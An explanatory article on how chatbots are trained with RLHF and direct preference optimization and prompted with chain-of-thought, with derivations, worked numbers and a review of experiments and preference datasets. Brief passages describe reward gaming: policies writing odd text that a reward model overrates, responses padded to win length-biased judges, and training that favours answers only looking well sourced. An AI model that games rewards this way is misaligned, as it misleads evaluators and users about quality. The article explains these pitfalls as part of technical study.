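# Direct preference optimization and chain-of-thought prompting: two ways to improve chatbots

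## How a chatbot is trained and prompted

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and chain-of-thought prompting are two methods of getting better answers from a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. DPO is a form of training that adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, to make it more likely to produce the sort of answer that people or other models have preferred. Chain-of-thought prompting changes the input instead of the weights. The user words the request, or adds solved examples to it, so that the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This method dates from 2022, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Any chatbot user can try chain-of-thought prompting, whereas DPO requires access to the weights, a collection of compared answers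 and the hardware to train on them.

### The probability of a response

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "learning" might be one token or two, "learn" and "-ing". The model uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks one, usually at random but weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end.

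The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. With x for the prompt, y for a response of m tokens and π for the model, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write this as

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens that come before the j-th. Researchers call π the policy, a word from reinforcement learning, because it is a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

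If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of the whole response is their product, 0.36. Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, so the product can become extremely small. For 200 tokens with a probability of one half each, it is about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which a computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. For the same 200 tokens, the natural logarithms add up to about −138.6, which is easy to store and compare. Logarithms also turn ratios into differences. This is useful because both DPO and the older training method described below depend on the ratio of a response's probability under the model in training to its probability under an earlier copy.

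In these terms DPO changes π, and a prompt changes x.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of the actual text. Zeng and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, a family of Meta models trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

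The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted the largest Llama 3.1 base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a fully trained assistant, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

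Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step in turning a pretrained model into a chatbot. The model trains on example prompts with good responses. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the classic account of how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses, and used about 13,000 prompts for SFT.

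An example shows the model one acceptable response but not what makes another response worse. Good examples are also expensive. Xiao and Zhu (2026) point out in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that people often find it hard to write the answer they want but much easier to recognize it among several. In the next stage of training, people therefore compare responses instead of writing them.

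### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as dispreferred (rejected). Ouyang and colleagues collected their pairs by having labellers rank four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so many of the labels reflect one person's taste.

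To use such data in training, developers need a model of how preferences arise. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, r, and that the higher score wins more often without always winning:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ is short for $r(x,y_1)$, the reward of the first response to prompt x, and $r_2$ is the same for the second. The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are 2 and 1, the probability that a judge prefers the first response is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, since only the difference matters. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that their labellers' demonstrations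 had an average reward of zero.

The model uses a single scale of scores to account for everyone's choices, which may not be possible. Zeng and colleagues construct a case that no set of scores can reproduce. Each of three people has consistent preferences, but two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

The reward model is a network that learns these scores. Developers typically take the SFT model, remove the layer that outputs token probabilities and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. For each pair the training loss is

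$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. When the preferred response scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31. When it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the weights get a much stronger push. As a check on whether their reward models had learned more than the habits of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The models predicted the choices of the people they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. That is nearly as often as two labellers agreed with each other.

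### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage of the classic recipe, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. The whole procedure, reward model included, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

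The first part is the average reward of the responses that the policy writes. The second part is the KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

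The penalty can outweigh a higher reward. For example, a response with reward 2 might have a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model, which makes the policy about 148 times as likely to write it. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which leaves a net reward of 1.5. A response with reward 1.8 whose probability has not changed has no penalty, so it scores higher.

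The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. It was trained on responses that resemble those of the SFT model, so its scores become less reliable as the policy's responses move further from them. Without the penalty, the policy can learn to produce odd text that scores highly. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Even with the penalty, Ouyang and colleagues' model got worse on some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the updates.

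The gains were still large. Labellers preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Why PPO was hard to run

Because the policy writes discrete tokens, this objective cannot be optimized by following its slope from the reward back to the weights. The standard method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the critic, estimates at every token how well the response is likely to score. PPO raises the probability of tokens that lead to a better result than the critic estimated and lowers the probability of tokens that lead to a worse one. It also limits how much any token's probability can gain from one batch, so that a lucky sample does not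 change the policy too much. The updated policy then writes responses for the next round.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses at least four models, which *Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists as the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Two of them are being trained, and these use most of the memory. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), a model in training needs roughly 18 bytes per weight to store the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records, while a frozen model needs about 2. If all four models have 7 billion weights, they need 280 gigabytes, not counting working memory, compared with 126 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model. A large graphics processor of the period had 80 gigabytes of memory.

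Research groups take shortcuts to fit training on their hardware. *Efficient RLHF* skipped full PPO training because of its "extreme cost" and instead trained small sets of added weights. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) kept one base model in memory and represented the other three models as small sets of weights added to it.

Besides needing a lot of memory, training is slow because the policy has to write fresh responses throughout, one token at a time. Training is also sensitive to its settings. The *Technical Survey* lists seven that interact, including the KL coefficient, the limit on each update and the length of the sampled responses, so tuning them one by one does not work well. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, attributed much of this sensitivity to the sparse reward signal, which scores a response without showing which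 words earned the score. They also found that the reward and the loss were poor guides to whether a run was stable, and advised watching the length of responses and the distance from the SFT model instead. As late as 2024, faithfully reproducing OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization still merited its own paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, much of which covers the coding choices that made the reproduction succeed.

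Direct preference optimization (DPO) was meant to remove the need for a separate reward model and for sampling during training by fitting the policy directly to the preference pairs.

### Prompting

Unlike the training steps described so far, prompting doesn't change the model's weights. A chatbot's prompt normally includes the conversation so far and the user's latest question, and often hidden instructions from the developer. In zero-shot prompting, the input states only the task. In few-shot prompting, it also includes some solved examples, called exemplars, before the new question. The exemplars change the input x, and therefore the probabilities of what comes next, only for that response.

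In a comparison by Ouyang and colleagues, a good prompt made GPT-3 behave more like an assistant, but not as much as training did. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before users' requests that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team compared the better prompt with their trained models. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT to GPT-3 without the prompt in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with it in 71%. Supervised fine-tuning worked better than the prompt, and reinforcement learning worked better than supervised fine-tuning.

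In arithmetic, by contrast, the content of the exemplar matters. Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with a boy who has 7 apples, eats 2, receives 5 and gives away 3. The model in their illustration answers 10 when asked zero-shot, and 12 when given a similar problem about marbles with only its final answer. It reaches the right answer, 7, only when the marble exemplar also shows the working, which is the idea of chain-of-thought prompting.

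A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being asked. Developers mostly build such models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the answer is right, so they don't need a reward model of human taste. Lambert describes how developers added RLVR to the recipe for Tülu 3 in late 2024, after training on about a million SFT examples and then about a million preference pairs. The RLVR stage used only about 10,000 prompts. RLVR's share of computing has grown quickly since.

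### How researchers measure the results

Four common tests in this literature have answers that a program can mark. GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, like the one about apples. MATH uses problems from high-school competitions and is considerably harder. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has fifteen questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. With so few questions, one lucky answer moves the score by several percentage points. GPQA contains multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be difficult even for a clever outsider with a search engine.

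Most chatbot requests have no answer key, so evaluators compare two models' responses to the same prompt and report a win rate, the share of comparisons that one model wins. The judge may be a person, but it is often another language model, which is faster and cheaper. AlpacaEval, a widely used test, compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Model judges tend to favour long responses, so a model can rank higher by padding its responses. To correct for this, length-controlled AlpacaEval statistically estimates what the win rate would be if both models' responses were equally long.

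## How DPO turns preference pairs into a training signal

Before DPO, researchers already knew an exact formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty in RLHF's objective, for any reward function. Reinforcement learning approaches that policy gradually, by sampling responses and scoring them. Rafailov and colleagues instead rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted that expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The resulting loss depends only on the policy, the reference model and the preference pairs.

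### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimize. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, both terms then fit inside one logarithm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

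This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing them by their total fixes that. The total is called the partition function, and the resulting distribution is π*:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

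The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, so the policy affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

In other words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses:

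| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best policy, β = 10 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

A heavy penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model, and as the penalty gets lighter, the policy shifts toward nearly always giving the response with the highest reward.

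This formula is hard to use directly for a real chatbot because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different sequences of 200 tokens, and even a rough estimate of the sum takes a lot of computation.

### From the reward to the loss

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

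The table's values for response B fit this. When β is 1, log(0.587/0.3) is 0.67 and log Z(x) is 1.33, which add up to the reward of 2.

The awkward term, β log Z(x), is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

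This equation connects people's choices directly to the best policy. What remains is to find a policy that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Replacing π* with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, where θ stands for its weights, factoring out β and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)\Big]$$

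This is an ordinary classification loss, like those used to train spam filters, but here the task is to tell which of two responses people preferred. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses, but Lambert notes that developers use that version far less.

### In what sense the policy is a reward model

DPO trains no separate network to score responses. However, its loss is the reward model's loss from classic RLHF, with one substitution. Where the reward model's score stood, DPO has the implicit reward

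$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

A response's implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. After training, anyone with both the trained model and the original can score a response by computing its log-probability under each. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

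Restricting the reward to the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where π is some policy, does not rule out any preferences, as Theorem 1 of Rafailov and colleagues shows. In the theorem, two reward functions are equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, because they then imply the same preferences and the same best policy. If β is above zero and the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, every reward function has an equivalent of this form. Subtracting β log Z(x) from a reward gives an equivalent reward, because that term depends only on the prompt, and the equation for the reward shows that the remainder has the required form. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one function of this form.

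The "some policy" in the theorem can assign any probabilities to responses. But a neural network has far fewer weights than there are possible responses, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then finds the closest reward function the network can express. Which function is closest depends on how often each comparison occurs in the data.

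Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can't raise the probability of the response worth 2 without lowering that of the response worth 3. If nearly all the pairs compare the responses worth 2 and 1, DPO raises θ to fit them. Raising θ from 0 to 0.5, for instance, changes the probabilities from a third each to 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88, even though the preference data contain no errors beyond the Bradley-Terry model's own randomness. RLHF with an accurate reward model would not lower the average reward. The example proves that this failure can happen, but not that it is common, because a real language model is much more flexible than this toy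 policy.

The implicit reward also differs from an ordinary reward model in how well it judges new responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The only difference was that the ordinary one scored a response from the network's internal representation of it, and the implicit one from the probabilities of its tokens. Across six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, the implicit version tended to do worse when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, because it relied more on the particular words. It did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

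The implicit reward model's weaker results probably don't come from having to write answers as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The task is to find a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it could not write a single valid route itself. It can judge routes it can't write because the implicit reward measures the relative change in a response's probability. If training raises that probability from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁶, the implicit reward at β = 0.1 rises by 0.92, but the model will still almost never write the response.

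### What each update does

The gradient of the loss shows how a preference pair changes the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to the gradient. The last bracket therefore pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's probability down. The factor σ(…) is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how hard the pair pushes. It equals the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that a judge would pick the rejected response. If the chosen response is ahead by 3 points, the weight is 0.05 and the pair has little effect. If it is behind by 3, the weight is 0.95. (An appendix to the original paper prints the two rewards inside σ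 in the wrong order. The main text and Lambert's derivation have them as here.)

This weighting saves effort on pairs the model already gets right, and it also helps keep the model's output coherent. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without such a weight, called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. Because a log-probability has no lower limit, the method can keep lowering it for rejected responses indefinitely. When asked to summarize a Reddit post, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then "when" over and over.

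Other researchers were also looking for ways to avoid reinforcement learning at the time, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes three of their methods. One of them, SLiC-HF, appeared slightly before DPO. Its ranking loss pushes the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses apart with constant strength until the chosen one leads by a fixed amount, then stops, whereas DPO's push weakens gradually. Unlike DPO, SLiC-HF compares the two probabilities without a reference model. To keep the policy from drifting, it adds a separate term that trains the policy to imitate good responses.

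### A worked example

Take one preference pair, with β at 0.1. At the start of training the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. After some updates, the numbers might be:

| | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, reference model | −20 | −18 |
| Log-probability, policy | −19 | −21 |
| Change | +1 | −3 |
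| Implicit reward (β × change) | 0.1 | −0.3 |

The margin, the difference between the implicit rewards, is 0.1 − (−0.3) = 0.4. The loss is now −log σ(0.4) = 0.513, and the weight has fallen to σ(−0.4) = 0.40. The reference model was about 7.4 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one, whereas the policy is about 7.4 times as likely to write the chosen response as the rejected one. The implicit rewards still imply only a 60% chance that a judge prefers the chosen response, so training on this pair continues to update the policy.

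The loss depends only on the margin. It would also be 0.513 if the policy's log-probabilities were −22 and −24, even though the chosen response would then be less likely than before training. This is a common problem in practice.

The margin is also relative to the reference model, so the loss can fall while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. With log-probabilities of −19.5 for the chosen response and −18.5 for the rejected one, the margin is 0.1 and the loss is 0.644, lower than at the start, but the policy is still 2.7 times as likely to write the rejected response. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that DPO matches RLHF only if the reference model is already good enough, meaning that its log-probability for the chosen response doesn't trail the rejected one's by more than the true reward difference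 divided by β. Here it trails by 2, so the true rewards would have to differ by more than 0.2.

A developer can use that condition to predict problems, but it probably does not distinguish DPO from RLHF. The partition function cancels whether or not the condition holds. If the true reward difference were 0.1, the exact RLHF optimum would also be 2.7 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the preferred one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF favours the rejected response in these cases, but they consider this the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. A poor reference model is therefore a problem for the objective both methods share.

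### What beta controls

In DPO, β converts changes in log-probability into implicit reward. To reach a margin of 1, the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has to widen by 10 when β is 0.1, but only by 2 when β is 0.5. A larger β should therefore keep the policy closer to the reference model, even though DPO has no separate KL penalty for β to scale.

In experiments with two 7-billion-weight models, *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found that lowering β generally improved scores on AlpacaEval 2, but the scores fell when β became too small.

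Small values of β call for caution partly because β also multiplies the whole gradient. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-probability gap is exactly β/2 in magnitude, so cutting β to a tenth also cuts the first updates to a tenth unless the developer raises the learning rate. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, measured the effect on a model with 4 billion weights. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, which fits the usual account. Below 0.002, the trend reversed, and at the smallest values the policy barely moved because the gradients were too weak. These values are far below the usual 0.1, and the optimizers that most developers use partly compensate by rescaling their steps, so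 the problem mostly appears when β is extremely small.

Loss values from runs with different β are also hard to compare. A loss of 0.513 can come from a log-probability gap that has widened by 4 at β = 0.1, or by 40 at β = 0.01. Kruzhilov found runs that had almost identical loss curves but differed several-fold in their KL divergence from the reference model. KL divergence and response quality are better guides for choosing β.

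### The training loop

The full procedure is short:

1. Start from an SFT model. Keep one frozen copy as the reference model and train another as the policy.
2. Collect preference pairs. Ideally, sample both responses from the SFT model and have people choose between them. With an existing dataset whose SFT model is unavailable, first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference.
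3. Take a batch of pairs. For each response, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the policy and under the reference model.
4. For each pair, subtract the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, for both responses. The margin m is β times the chosen response's result minus the rejected response's result. The loss is −log σ(m).
5. Average the loss over the batch, compute the gradient and update the policy's weights.
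6. Go back to step 3 with the next batch.

Once the pairs exist, the model does not have to generate text during training. It only computes the probabilities of the tokens in existing responses, which is much faster because it can process a whole response at once. DPO also needs less memory than PPO. If each model has 7 billion weights, DPO's two models take 140 gigabytes, half of what PPO's four need. Since the reference model never changes, developers can compute its log-probabilities once, before training, and then remove it from memory.

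For most of their experiments, Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rose to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summarization they raised β to 0.5. According to Lambert, other developers took time after DPO's release in May 2023 to work out which data and settings to use, and the learning rate had to be surprisingly low. Zephyr-β, released that October, was the first of many popular models to use the method.

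Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of an open-source training library, has the same defaults for β and the learning rate. Its default learning rate is a fiftieth of the one in the company's general training software. During a run, the program records the implicit rewards, the average margin and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It also records the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately, so a developer can see whether the margin is growing because chosen responses are becoming more likely or only because rejected ones are becoming less likely.

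### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering a single message from a user.

The film review experiment was the cleanest test of the mathematics because the true reward was known. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, on IMDb film reviews and had it write four completions for each of 25,000 review openings. They used a sentiment classifier, which scored how positive each completion was, both to create the preferences and to evaluate the trained models. Every 100 training steps, they recorded each policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model. They did 22 runs with different settings, using DPO, PPO, unlikelihood training and fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

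DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It even beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward model. Since that version had the correct reward, its shortfall must have come from the optimization, which supports replacing reinforcement learning with a simple loss. Still, each method was tested with only a few settings, and making a review positive is a much simpler goal than being helpful.

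For summaries, the team used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and preference pairs that other researchers had collected for Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At higher temperatures, which make token choice more random, PPO's results could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's held up much better. DPO also had a higher best result than best-of-N sampling, in which the SFT model writes several responses and a reward model picks one.

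People also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, choosing them in 58% of 272 judgments, with a margin of error of at least six percentage points. The judges were volunteers, mostly Stanford students in technical subjects. They agreed with each other on only 65% of these comparisons, which suggests that many of the summaries were close in quality.

The human study also showed how much the results depended on the instructions to GPT-4. When the prompt asked only which summary better covered the important points, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 47% of the time, so PPO won. When the prompt also asked for concision, GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time. The researchers used the concision prompt for their main results because they had noticed that GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The human judgments support that choice, but DPO's four-point lead over PPO looks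 fragile because a change of wording can reverse the order.

The difference was larger on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither model had seen in its preference training. Compared with the summaries that came with the articles, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, while PPO's won 26% and 23%. DPO did better even though PPO had also trained on extra Reddit posts without preference labels.

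The dialogue test used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic with 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses and a label for the better one. No suitable SFT model existed, so the team fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, on the chosen responses and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the models' responses with the chosen responses in the test data. DPO was the only method requiring a modest amount of computation that improved on the chosen responses.

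This test had no working PPO baseline. The team tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than plain Pythia. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. That is a respectable result, since best-of-128 requires generating 128 responses to every question, but it doesn't show how DPO would compare with a well-trained PPO model.

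The chosen responses were not always good, either. In one example, the user asked what 7 plus 2 is, and the chosen response was 11. The DPO model answered 9, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 picked 11 as the better answer and called it accurate.

GPT-4 was the main judge for both summaries and dialogue, and no model in the experiments had more than 6 billion weights. Rafailov and colleagues left it to future work to test larger models and to find out whether a slight drop in performance late in the dialogue training indicated over-optimization. PPO did slightly better than DPO in several later studies with other models and data.

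## Where the preference pairs come from and what they teach

DPO learns only from the contrast between the two responses in a preference pair. Any consistent difference between chosen and rejected responses can therefore change the policy, even if the developer did not mean to reward it. To create these pairs, developers can ask people to compare responses or have a strong model score them. They can also skip judging and treat a stronger model's response as chosen and a weaker model's as rejected.

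### Human comparisons

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the kind of dialogue data that Rafailov and colleagues later used to test DPO. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, choosing between two responses at each turn before continuing the conversation. They picked the more helpful and honest response when the goal was helpfulness. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful of the two, so training has to treat their pick as the rejected response.

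The core of the dataset has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, with improved models, added 74,000 on helpfulness but only 2,000 on harmlessness.

The workers used their own sense of what was helpful, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time. Few workers checked facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, so some pairs favor responses that only look well sourced.

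### Responses scored by a strong model

Anthropic soon replaced part of this human work. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), it used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons made by a model following a written list of principles, along with 135,296 helpfulness comparisons made by people.

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a model to judge all their data. They collected 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, respond to each. GPT-4 then scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave it all four responses together so that it would apply the same standard to each, and required it to explain its scores. This produced about 340,000 pairs. The DPO model Zephyr-β was trained on this dataset.

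GPT-4's scores matched human preferences fairly well. A reward model trained only on those scores predicted people's choices in four other datasets 66.8% of the time on average, roughly as often as people agree with each other.

Models from the same family tend to write in a similar style, so Cui and colleagues included both strong and weak members of a family in the pool. That way the same style would appear in both preferred and rejected responses, and a model in training would be less likely to mistake it for quality.

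### Pairs from a stronger and a weaker model

Developers can also make pairs without a judge. They have two models respond to every prompt, usually a larger and a smaller one from the same family, and mark the larger model's response as chosen. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that such pairs work because the policy learns from the gap in quality between the responses, which they call the delta. If so, a pair can improve a policy even when the chosen response is no better than what the policy already writes and SFT on that response would make the policy worse.

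Their simplest test counted the bold section headings in a model's responses. Llama 3.2 3B originally averaged 5.9 per response. After SFT on responses with three headings, it averaged 4.4. After DPO on pairs where a response with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81, making nearly every word a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs where both responses had three headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. SFT moves a model towards the example, whereas DPO moves it in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one and can take it far past both.

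A more realistic test started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 before preference training. The original preference data covered 271,000 prompts, with responses from models of up to 72 billion weights. Scoring those responses with GPT-4o cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from small models. The scores below are averages over 11 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and other skills.

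| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Tülu-3-8B after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | various, mostly stronger | 63.0 |

The best pair of small models matched the original data, even though GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for the original ones. The larger model's response isn't always better, but GPT-4o preferred it in 80.5% of these pairs. Training on GPT-4o's choices instead gave a similar average of 62.9.

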